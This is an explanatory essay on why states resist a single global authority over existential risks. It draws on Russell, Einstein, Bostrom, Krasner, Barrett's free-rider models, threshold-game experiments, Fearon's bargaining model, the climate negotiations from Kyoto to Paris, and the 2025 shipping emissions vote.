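# Why states resist a single global authority over existential risks

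## What a global body would do and what states would give up

An existential risk is a danger that could kill all humans or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, runaway climate change and advanced AI. All of them cross borders. A virus that escapes from a laboratory in one country, for example, would soon reach people whose governments had no say in how the laboratory operated. Since 1945 a number of scientists and philosophers have therefore argued for a global body, a single worldwide institution with the authority to make binding decisions about such risks, but no such body exists.

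Some of these writers went further and wanted a world state, a global body that also has the final say on the use of force. Supporters and opponents often treat the two ideas as the same, although a government might accept a more limited global body but oppose a world state.

### The case for a global body

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) when he heard that Nagasaki had been bombed. He argued that either war or civilisation must end, and that ending war would take an international authority with the sole power to make atomic weapons. It would control all uranium, take over every existing bomb and bomb factory, and keep armed forces strong enough to guard them. He did not expect governments to agree, because he thought the United States and the Soviet Union would each refuse to pool their arms on the ground that "the other is not to be trusted".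 His fallback was for America to use its temporary lead to force disarmament on everyone else, through one or two short wars if necessary.

The premise that sovereign states make war inevitable is older than the atomic bomb. Anta (2022), in *Bertrand Russell*, traces it to a 1916 article in which Russell held that war would continue as long as there were many sovereign states, each with its own army. Albert Einstein took the same view in *Control of Atomic Bomb* (1945): "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, wars are inevitable." He thought the bomb had only made war more destructive. He guessed that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity but still leave enough people and books to rebuild civilisation, so he was not describing an existential catastrophe in the modern sense.

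Einstein proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union commit all their military strength to a world government, with the Soviets writing the first draft of its constitution to ease their distrust. It would have power over all military matters, and it could intervene in a country where a minority oppressed the majority, creating the kind of instability that leads to war. Einstein admitted that he feared tyranny from such a government, but he feared another war more. By 1947 he also wanted to deny members the right to secede, and he accepted civil war as one of the risks, in a passage that The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008) reprints.

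For a few years this was a political movement as well as an idea. Its first world congress met at Montreux in Switzerland in 1947, and Yunker (2015), in *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, sets out the six points of the declaration that followed:

- membership open to all nations
- transfer of legislative, executive and judicial powers over world affairs
- world law that applies directly to individuals
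- supranational armed forces, with national forces cut to what internal policing needs
- ownership of atomic development and of other discoveries capable of mass destruction
- taxes of its own

In Britain, more than eighty members of Parliament backed a "Crusade for World Government". Anta reports that the campaign wanted a constituent assembly with one delegate for every million people. Four leading Soviet scientists replied to Einstein's open letter to the UN General Assembly that world government would serve capitalist monopolies. Yunker quotes the Soviet writer E. A. Korovin, who objected that supporters of world government were counting on a voting majority to dictate to everyone else. By the time the Korean War began in 1950, the movement had lost any near-term prospect of success.

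No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and most people came to assume that mutual fear would keep it that way. This doesn't refute Einstein's premise that another war would come, because he declined to say when. But a forecast without a date gives a government little reason to give up its army now.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made the argument without claiming that great powers must fight. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. All of these could solve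 global coordination problems. Bostrom's premise is that some of those problems, such as dangerous arms races, may have no solution while there are many independent agencies at the highest level.

Bostrom also gave the best reason to fear a singleton, which is that a bad one would face none of the pressures that can correct a bad state. A state with a ruinous system loses ground to its competitors, some of its people leave, and its reformers can point to somewhere better.

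Bostrom's later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is more exact about what would have to change. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom describes the present world as a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a grave crime. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate where vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely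 unless the world leaves this condition. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Different black balls call for different remedies. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, each state would need better policing within its borders. If a new weapon instead gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, domestic policing would not help, because the danger would come from states. For this case, Bostrom wants global governance that could ban the weapon, have existing stocks dismantled and inspect every state as intrusively as necessary. Both domestic policing and global governance would be needed if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions. A single country that refused to monitor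 its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would then endanger everyone, and a global body would have to overrule it.

Bostrom treats it as an open question whether there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there isn't. Against the idea that states could wait until a danger came into view, he points to the Cold War, when both sides accepted that annihilation was possible and decades of effort still produced only limited disarmament. That is good evidence against relying on a last-minute agreement, but it is also evidence that states would refuse a stronger institution. Bostrom leaves the drawbacks of surveillance and global power almost entirely aside and gives no overall verdict. He therefore offers one reason for a global body, and its weight depends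 on how probable his vulnerable world hypothesis is. That reason doesn't specifically favour a body that all states share. He notes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough, which is close to Russell's position in 1945.

### Which parts of sovereignty are at stake

Sovereignty is a state's recognised right to decide matters within its territory without a higher authority. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001), the political scientist Stephen Krasner separates four meanings of the word. *International legal sovereignty* is recognition by other states that a territory is independent and able to sign treaties. *Vattelian sovereignty*, named after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's own affairs. *Domestic sovereignty* concerns the structure of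 authority inside the state and how well it works. *Interdependence sovereignty* is the ability to control what crosses the border.

A state can have one kind of sovereignty without another. During the Cold War, the governments of eastern Europe had full international recognition, but the Soviet Union interfered heavily in how they ran their countries.

A global body would mainly reduce states' Vattelian sovereignty. An inspector with a right to enter a laboratory is an outside authority, and so is a council whose ruling binds a government that voted against it. States would keep their international recognition, provided that they joined by treaty. Krasner says that members of the European Union used their legal sovereignty, the power to make agreements, to compromise their Vattelian sovereignty. Control over borders might even grow. No government can keep a virus out on its own, and a body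 that stopped outbreaks at the source would restore some of the control that states have already lost. The effect on domestic sovereignty would vary with the risk. A cap on emissions can leave each government to choose its own methods, whereas the surveillance in Bostrom's pandemic case would change how a state treats its own citizens.

States have never had complete sovereignty. By Krasner's account, every major peace treaty since 1648 has breached the Westphalian model, and in the nineteenth century committees of foreign bondholders regulated financial activities in some Balkan states. He distinguishes contracting, in which rulers accept limits on condition that others do the same and nobody ends up worse off, from imposition, in which stronger states force terms on a target too weak to refuse. Advocates of a global body nearly always have contracting in mind, but governments that remember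 imposition may not trust that contracting is what they would get.

States that agree to hand over authority do so through delegation or pooling. Delegation gives an independent international staff, court or agency the power to act or decide. EU members, for instance, let the European Court of Justice rule on what EU law requires of them. Pooling means making joint decisions by vote, so that a majority can bind a state against its will, as when EU ministers pass a law over the objections of a few governments.

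The sovereignty cost of an agreement is the freedom of action, control or status that a state loses under it, and its size may be hard to judge from the agreement's text. *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (Blitz, 2000) reproduces a letter of November 1947 in which Einstein explained to Russell why Moscow had balked at the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Inspection on that scale would have brought many Westerners into the country, and Einstein thought the Soviet leadership saw this as a threat to "Russia's inner balance". The same inspections would have had a much lower sovereignty cost for an open society.

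### A ladder of authority

Existing institutions differ widely in how much they require states to give up. They can be ranked by how much they depend on those states' continuing consent, with the least dependent at the top.

| Rung | Example | Whom it can bind | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | UN General Assembly | Nobody, outside UN matters such as the budget | No single state; each has one vote |
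| Forum with treaty duties | UN climate convention | States that have ratified, and only to what they accepted | In practice almost any determined state, since decisions go by consensus |
| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Nobody | Governments, which approve its summaries line by line |
| Inspectorate | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States with a safeguards agreement | No veto on its board, but a state can decline to sign |
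| Majority-vote rule-maker | European Union | All members, including those that lose the vote | A large enough minority; any one member on tax and most foreign policy |
| Enforcer | UN Security Council | All UN members | Any of the five permanent members |
| World state | None | Everyone | No state |

The climate convention is legally binding, but it ranks near the bottom in authority over states because its members never agreed on a voting rule for substantive matters. The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has powers of entry under agreements that each state signs. Its board can decide by majority vote that a country is in breach, but it can then do little more than suspend some benefits of membership and report the matter to the Security Council.

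The European Union has gone furthest in pooling sovereignty. On most subjects, a law passes if 55 per cent of member governments, representing 65 per cent of the population, support it, and governments that opposed it must still apply it. But the EU is a regional body with no army to stop a member from leaving, and Britain left in 2020.

On paper, the UN Security Council is the strongest institution states have built. It can impose sanctions or authorise war, and its decisions bind states that are not on the Council. A decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, France or Britain. Those five also own the great majority of the world's nuclear weapons, so the Council cannot act against the governments most able to cause a nuclear catastrophe. Enlarging it would not change that. In *Does the World Need a Government?*, a summary of a London conference,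 Crawford (2025) reports the political scientist Daniele Archibugi's point that proposals which fail usually have majority support but are vetoed by a few permanent members, often just one. The Council also has no troops of its own and must borrow them from member states.

No world government exists, and people disagree about what would count as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) lists the international lawyer Richard Falk's minimum requirements as compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with means of enforcement, and some central leadership. Going from the Security Council to Falk's minimum would be a far larger step than any between lower levels of global authority.

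### Authority over one risk, and a world state

Many of the best-known objections apply only to a world government with general powers and no rival. Immanuel Kant warned in the eighteenth century that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. The American scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter rejects world government because its size and scope would threaten individual liberty. These are weak objections to a body that licenses laboratories working on dangerous pathogens and has no authority over schools, courts or borders.

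Yunker bases his proposal on this difference. He concedes that the federation proposed in the 1940s, with its monopoly of heavy weapons, would carry an unacceptable risk of tyranny. His own limited version would let members keep their armies and leave when they liked. According to Crawford's summary of the London conference, the political scientist Eva Erman similarly argued that global democracy needs only "sufficient stateness", meaning supranational lawmaking and perhaps courts, but not necessarily a supranational executive. Bostrom also has a limited institution in mind, one that must be able to settle the few disputes that could end in devastation but need not make states cooperate on anything else.

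A narrow remit does not remove every objection. A government that has to admit inspectors to its laboratories will still ask whether its rivals are cheating, who pays, and whether the rules bind strong states as tightly as weak ones. It may also doubt that the remit will stay narrow, and for nuclear weapons that doubt is reasonable. The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, who drafted a detailed plan for world law in 1958, argued that if nations kept even a tenth of their armaments, no practicable world police force could deal with a revolt. Bostrom raises the possibility that the global institution might hold its own nuclear arsenal to guard against any state that broke the ban. Such a body would have the final say on the use of force, however narrow its formal remit. Yunker's federation avoids this only because a nuclear power could ignore it or leave.

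The distinction is much easier to maintain for climate change. Dangerous levels of emissions take time to build up, as Bostrom points out, so an authority can hold polluters to account afterwards and tolerate a few who evade it. It would need accurate measurements and severe penalties, but it could leave national armies in place.

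## Free-riding: why a shared danger does not produce a stable agreement

Even a body limited to one risk needs members, and nobody can make a sovereign state join. A government would be safer if other countries cut their emissions or policed their laboratories, but it would enjoy most of that safety without signing the agreement itself. Economists call this free-riding, and it can prevent an agreement even when every government wants to avert the danger.

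### Barrett's model

The economist Scott Barrett set out what became the standard analysis in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No third party can enforce a treaty between states, so Barrett asked which treaties would hold without one. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his model, each country decides whether to sign. The signatories then choose the level of effort that is best for them as a group, and every other country does what is best for itself.

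Barrett's 1994 version was so complicated that he relied on simulations for many of its results. *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences* (Kolstad 2014) describes a simpler version, from later work by Barrett and others, that needs only arithmetic. Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and each can make one unit of effort or none. Making a unit costs a country 10 and gives every country, including the one that made it, a benefit of 3.

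A country acting alone would give up 10 to gain 3, so it does nothing. If all 100 countries make the effort, each gives up 10 and gains 3 from every country's effort, or 300, for a net gain of 290. In a treaty among three countries, each would give up 10 and gain 9, so they would not carry it out. Four is the smallest group whose members would gain more than they give up.

| Countries in the treaty | Net gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | What a member would get by leaving |
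|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (they make no effort) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 50 | 140 | 150 | 147 |
| 100 | 290 | no outsiders | 297 |

The treaty of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would stop, and the leaver would lose its gain of 2. Outsiders gain 12 without contributing, and any one of them would gain only 5 by joining. A treaty of five is unstable because a member that left would raise its gain from 5 to 12 while the other four carried on. In any larger treaty, too, a country that leaves saves 10 and gives up only 3. The stable treaty produces a total gain of 1,160 for the world, 4 per cent of the 29,000 available.

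A global body that could compel all 100 countries would deliver the full 290 to each. But governments would have to create that body by treaty, and each country would do slightly better by staying outside while the other 99 submitted to it.

Higher stakes make the stable treaty smaller. If each unit of effort gave every country 6 instead of 3, cooperation would be worthwhile with just two countries, and the stable treaty would have only two members. If each unit gave only 0.11, cooperation would require 91 countries to be worthwhile, but full cooperation would then gain each country just 1. Barrett likewise found in 1994 that a treaty could attract many members mainly when there was little to gain from it.

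If extinction counts as a finite loss, a government's reason to help prevent it depends on how much its own effort changes the odds, and for most countries that is very little. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), Barrett accepts that if the possible loss were infinitely bad, every country would put its economy on a war footing, whatever the others did. But people accept small risks of dying for modest benefits, so they do not treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad.

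### What the result depends on

Barrett's most important assumption is that after a country leaves, the remaining members do whatever is then best for them. A rival school assumes that the whole treaty collapses as soon as any country leaves, and concludes that a treaty of all countries can hold. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, attribute the difference between the two schools' results entirely to these assumptions. In the example, collapse would mean 99 countries each giving up 287 to punish one that had gained 7. Few governments would believe that threat. A clause that brought the treaty into force only when all 100 had ratified it would have the same weakness, because the last country to hold out could expect the other 99 to drop the clause.

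The example also assumes that outsiders enjoy the full benefit, that countries decide once, and that they cannot pay each other or link the treaty to anything else. Its assumption that costs and benefits rise in a straight line matters less. According to Grabisch and colleagues, the early models typically predicted two or three members, and a common version with rising marginal costs never produces more than four. Goodwill between governments does not necessarily make treaties larger. When Kolstad assumed that countries also cared about fairness and the common good, individual countries did more on their own, but the stable treaties became smaller.

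*Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) models countries that differ in population, as real ones do, and finds that a country joins a treaty only if the other members together have no more than twice its own population. By that rule, a country of 10 million people would stay out of any treaty whose other members had more than 20 million between them. Large countries have more reason to act because they suffer more of the damage themselves. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses this to estimate that, without a treaty, countries would make about 12 per cent of the best level of effort on climate change.

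### When disaster strikes at a threshold

In Barrett's basic model, each unit of effort does the same amount of good, but some dangers don't work this way. Suppose the same 100 countries all know that they will each lose 300 in a disaster unless every one of them makes the effort. If the other 99 contribute, the last country can save 10 by holding back, but it will lose 300. No country gains by leaving, so universal effort is stable. But universal neglect is stable too, because a government that expects even one other country to hold back would waste its 10 by contributing. Every government prefers universal effort, so the problem is whether they trust each other to contribute. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

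The eradication of smallpox had this structure. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a later paper by Barrett, explains that once every other country had eliminated the disease, a country gained from doing the same because it could then stop using a costly and risky vaccine. A treaty can help a great deal in such a case by showing each government that the others intend to act.

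The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested a threshold game in the laboratory in 2008. Six students each received €40 and played ten rounds, contributing €0, €2 or €4 in each without talking to one another. If the group's contributions reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If not, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. If everyone contributed €2 every round, each player was certain to keep €20, compared with an expected €4 if nobody contributed. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target. In other versions the probability of loss was 50 or 10 per cent, which gave players less reason to contribute. At 10 per cent, a player who kept everything could expect €36.

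Barrett blames the ban on talking for the failures. He recasts the game as a treaty under which each of the six players pays €20. If one dropped out, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them and leave the remaining €36 to the dropout. The dropout would pay it to avoid disaster, and would end up with €4 instead of €20. So nobody would drop out, provided the other five could commit before the sixth decided. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) supports his diagnosis. In its experiment, even minimal communication helped groups of three, seven and eleven to act.

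Other researchers have varied how much money players receive and how they are grouped. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated Milinski's 90 per cent game as a baseline, then gave players unequal sums, from €20 to €60. As the title suggests, the burden fell unfairly. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* (2022) compared single groups of nine with groups divided into three teams of three. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom favoured action by many bodies at different levels over reliance on one global agreement.

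### Uncertain thresholds

In these games the players knew exactly how much they had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when they don't. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and split them into groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions of the game. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, each player lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. The players could first propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

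| What players did not know | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips proposed for the group | Average chips bought by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: 150 chips needed, €15 at stake | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| The loss, anywhere from €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
| The threshold, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation. The players' incentives explain why. When the threshold was known to be 150 chips and a group had exactly reached it, a player who held one back saved at most €1 and lost €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth cut the risk of disaster by only one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. Every chip also paid each player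 5 cents, so a player who spent €1 on another chip got back 20 cents while the group as a whole gained €2, which is the same free-riding problem as in the original model.

Players were also more likely to keep their pledges when they knew the threshold. Of those who knew it, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and a single player who broke a pledge caused each of the two failures. When players did not know the threshold, groups proposed higher targets, but at least three-quarters of players bought fewer chips than they had pledged. The Paris Agreement on climate change relies on national pledges and regular reviews of them. Barrett (2016) reports an experiment on that arrangement in which review raised players' targets and pledges but did not change their contributions.

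Groups can tolerate some uncertainty. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg calculated a threshold for the range of uncertainty. Groups tended to succeed when the range was narrower than this threshold and to fail when it was wider.

The thresholds for existential risks are probably too uncertain to sustain cooperation. Nobody knows exactly how much warming would set off a runaway change, how many laboratories can handle dangerous pathogens before one causes a catastrophe, or how capable an AI system can become before people lose control of it. Nor can anyone find out by trial and error, because crossing the threshold might leave nobody to learn from it. A government can accept that the danger is real and still reason that one more laboratory, or one more year of emissions, will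 hardly change the odds. If the Magdeburg result carries over to states, research that located the threshold more precisely might change that reasoning, but more research on how terrible the catastrophe would be is unlikely to.

For some risks the threshold is clear but very high, as in Bostrom's pandemic case, where every country must take part. Each government would then have good reason to do its part if it trusted all the others to do theirs, but that would mean trusting nearly 200 states, some of which can barely govern their own territory.

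### What students can show about states

Barrett and Dannenberg changed what the players knew and kept the rest of the game the same, so the collapse must have come from the uncertain threshold. No comparison of real treaties could isolate the cause so cleanly. The experiment also contradicted one of the model's predictions, that groups with an uncertain threshold would buy nothing. They bought nearly 80 chips on average.

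It is much harder to say how far states would behave the same way. The worst disaster in the Magdeburg game cost a student €20 that the experimenters had just handed out, and the design ensured that no student lost their own money. The players were equals and believed what the experimenters told them about the odds, whereas governments differ enormously in power, dispute the science and answer to people at home. Kolstad warns that findings about individuals who contribute to a common good do not necessarily apply to countries.

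*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016) came closer to real negotiations by letting some groups choose representatives to play for them. The 630 participants were students from five German universities. The chosen representatives tended to contribute little and leave others to make up the shortfall. If voters choose the same way, governments may bargain harder than the students in Magdeburg did.

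### Ways to enlarge the coalition

Governments deal with each other for decades, so a country that leaves a treaty this year may be punished later. Kolstad cites work showing that credible punishments can sustain full cooperation among countries that are patient enough. Barrett had already modelled a repeated game in 1994, but he allowed only punishments that the other members would not later prefer to call off, and he still found that a treaty could do little when many countries shared the problem. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) adds that the limit varies widely, with three countries too many for some problems and 200 able to cooperate fully on others. Repetition helps least against a sudden catastrophe, because there may be no later round in which to punish anyone.

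Grabisch and colleagues find that a charge for leaving can also produce a larger stable treaty. In the example of 100 countries, a charge of more than 7 would keep everyone in once they had joined. But governments would have to agree to the charge beforehand, and someone would have to collect it. Einstein's wish to deny members of a world government the right to secede was a more drastic version of the same idea.

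In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett concludes that side payments by themselves have almost no effect on what a treaty can sustain, because the payments also need enforcing. If a fifth country joined the treaty of four, the existing members would gain 12 between them and the newcomer would lose 7, so they could pay it 8 and all five would be better off. But each of the original four would then net 3, and could get 12 by leaving while the other four kept contributing. Nordhaus also sees any split of the gains as unstable when a majority can decide it. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80.

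Nordhaus prefers trade penalties. Members of his proposed climate club would adopt a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, through a tax or tradable permits, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested this in a model of 15 countries and regions, using four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no country joined at any of the four carbon prices.

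| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 18 per cent | All regions join at a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent |
| $50 | 36 per cent | A tariff of 5 per cent secures over 90 per cent of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72 per cent | Even 10 per cent does not bring in every region |

In his example, the United States is deciding whether to join a club of all the other rich countries, which has a $25 carbon price. Without a tariff on non-members, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off, because it would avoid $15.6 billion in trade losses and gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on non-members. Most of the benefit to the United States therefore comes from taxing non-members. That benefit would shrink as more countries joined, although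 the penalty for leaving would remain.

Tariffs on countries that stay out of a treaty are a serious answer to the claim that only a world authority can overcome free-riding. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, as a working precedent because it restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Tariffs are also more credible than a threat to abandon the treaty, since in Nordhaus's model a moderate tariff benefits the countries that impose it.

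The model assumes that nobody retaliates, and Nordhaus wants trade law amended to forbid retaliation. A country determined to stay out could ignore such a rule, and a trade war would remove much of the members' gain. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett himself warned that powerful trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy. Nordhaus offers his figures as an extended example and says that the danger to the world trading system must be weighed against the benefit to the climate.

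The failure at a carbon price of $100 matters most for existential risks. As the carbon price rises, the cost of joining increases steeply, while the cost of the tariff stays the same. A tariff of a few per cent may persuade a government to accept a moderate carbon price, but it is much less likely to persuade a government to give up a weapon or technology it thinks its survival depends on.

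## Who pays and who decides: the climate negotiations

The countries in Barrett's model are identical, so they only have to decide whether to sign. Real governments have to agree on terms first, and in climate negotiations they have argued for more than thirty years about who should cut emissions and who should pay.

### Why a lasting deal is harder to reach

The political scientist James Fearon modelled bargaining and enforcement together in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. They then carry out the deal, and each is tempted to cheat. Fearon agreed with earlier theorists that states are less tempted to cheat when they expect to deal with each other for decades. But he added that a long future also makes good terms more valuable,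 which gives each state a reason to hold out for them.

Suppose two countries face a shared danger and could set up a body to control it. The body would be worth 10 a year to each country and cost 10 a year in total to run. One country must pay 6 and the other 4, but either could pay the larger share. The one that pays 6 gains 4 a year after its payment, and the one that pays 4 gains 6. Until one of them accepts the larger share, the body won't be set up and neither will gain anything. Their agreement will last as long as the danger does, unless a country stops paying. That country would get the benefit without paying for a year, and then the body would collapse for good.

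| How long the danger lasts | What the country paying 6 saves by cheating in the first year | What it loses afterwards | Longest wait worth making for the smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 | 8 | 1 year |
| 12 years | 6 | 44 | 4 years |
| 60 years | 6 | 236 | 20 years |

With 60 years ahead, nobody would cheat. But a country that accepts the larger share at once gains 4 a year for 60 years, or 240. If it waits and the other country accepts the larger share after 20 years, it gains 6 a year for the remaining 40, which is also 240. It therefore gains more by waiting if the other country gives way in less than 20 years. The other country can make the same calculation, and while both wait, neither has any protection.

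Fearon's states care less about the distant future than about the present, so they do not wait for ever. If neither gives way at once, the expected delay in his model is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x − y is the difference between the two deals, r is the yearly rate at which governments discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses every year without a deal. In his worked example the difference is 1, each state loses 5 a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent, which gives an expected delay of one year. At a discount rate of 2 per cent it would be five. Delay also grows when the lack of a deal costs little from day to day, and an existential risk may cost a government nothing visible until the year it strikes.

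The terms of a permanent global body would include its voting rules, which would affect who wins every later dispute about money. A government has more reason to hold out over these rules than over a single budget.

The model's weak point is that it allows only two deals. Fearon admits that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when states can compromise between the two. They may agree immediately if each knows what the other will accept, but otherwise a government may still hold out to show that it can live without a deal. States can also lower the stakes by agreeing to reopen the terms every few years. Fearon's evidence comes mostly from trade and arms control. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for instance, the key concessions came in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired.

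He also concludes that states have no reason to bargain hard over a deal they expect to be unenforceable, and that they may sign something vague for political reasons.

### From Kyoto to Paris

The 1992 UN climate convention gave all countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", and in 1995 its members agreed that the next round of binding commitments would exempt developing countries. The U.S. Senate responded with *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which passed by 95 votes to 0. *S. Res. 98* said the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound rich countries to new limits without also binding developing countries to new limits in the same period. The resolution was only advice to the president, but he could not ratify a treaty without the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

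The senators pointed out that developing countries' emissions were rising fast and could overtake those of the rich countries by 2015. Developing countries replied that the rich had put most of the extra carbon dioxide in the air and become rich by doing so. In 1997 the average American emitted about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the average Chinese person less than 3 and the average Indian about 1. Both sides had their facts right. They disagreed about whether to divide the costs according to future total emissions or according to past emissions and emissions per person, and scientific evidence could not settle that.

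The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 bound rich countries to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent on average from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. It set no limits for anyone else, which met the developing countries' demand but failed the Senate's first condition. President Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. To keep Japan, Canada and Russia in, the other members then let them count more of the carbon their forests absorbed toward their targets. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30 per cent, but it could escape this by refusing a target for that period or by leaving. Canada, far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave.

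At Copenhagen in 2009, many governments wanted a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol that included both the United States and China. The United States would not accept binding limits unless China did too, but China refused them and resisted outside checks on what it did at home. Developing countries wanted to keep Kyoto, which bound only rich countries. In the last hours, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled on a short accord under which each country would list its own pledge instead of accepting a binding target. In return, the large developing countries put forward pledges, and rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020, a sum they first reached in 2022. A handful of governments, including those of Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, objected to the accord, so the conference could only "take note" of it rather than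 adopt it.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 turned the approach improvised at Copenhagen into a treaty. Every country must submit a target every five years and report on its progress, but it chooses the target itself and breaks no explicit rule if it misses it. A committee oversees compliance, and the treaty requires it to be "non-punitive". Rich countries dropped their formal demand that everyone accept the same kind of limit, and poor countries gave up their old exemption. Small island states won an article recognizing the losses that climate change causes, but the accompanying decision ruled out using it as a basis for liability or compensation. Just before the final session, American lawyers noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. Negotiators changed the word to "should", because a legal duty might have meant the treaty needed Senate approval.

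Fearon's argument fits this history fairly well. Governments deadlocked over shares when the shares were meant to be binding, and they agreed once each could choose its own and revise it five years later. But the free-rider model also predicts that states will sign a treaty that requires little beyond what they would do anyway, and the climate record is consistent with both explanations. Fearon himself lists domestic politics as another cause of delay, and the Senate's role shows how much domestic politics mattered here.

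President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, although the agreement imposed no penalties and his government could have lowered its own target. That month he also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention and dozens of other international bodies.

### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping regulator, came close to creating a stronger arrangement. Its Net-Zero Framework would have put the first global price on any industry's emissions. Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. A ship that missed the fuel standard would have paid $100 per excess tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, rising to $380 for emissions beyond a second, more lenient limit, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. The money, perhaps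 $11–12 billion a year at first, would have gone into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. In April 2025 governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions.

Governments met again in October to adopt the shipping framework, but voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year. The United States had campaigned hard against it. In August, four cabinet members (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025) had declared that the country would accept no environmental agreement that "unduly or unfairly burdens the United States", which was close to the Senate's position in 1997. American officials threatened the framework's supporters with tariffs, port fees, visa restrictions on their sailors and sanctions on their officials. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) reports European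 Commission officials' claim that American negotiators also threatened their European counterparts personally. Economists had proposed trade penalties as a way to bring countries into a climate club, but the United States used the threat of such penalties to stop countries from joining one.

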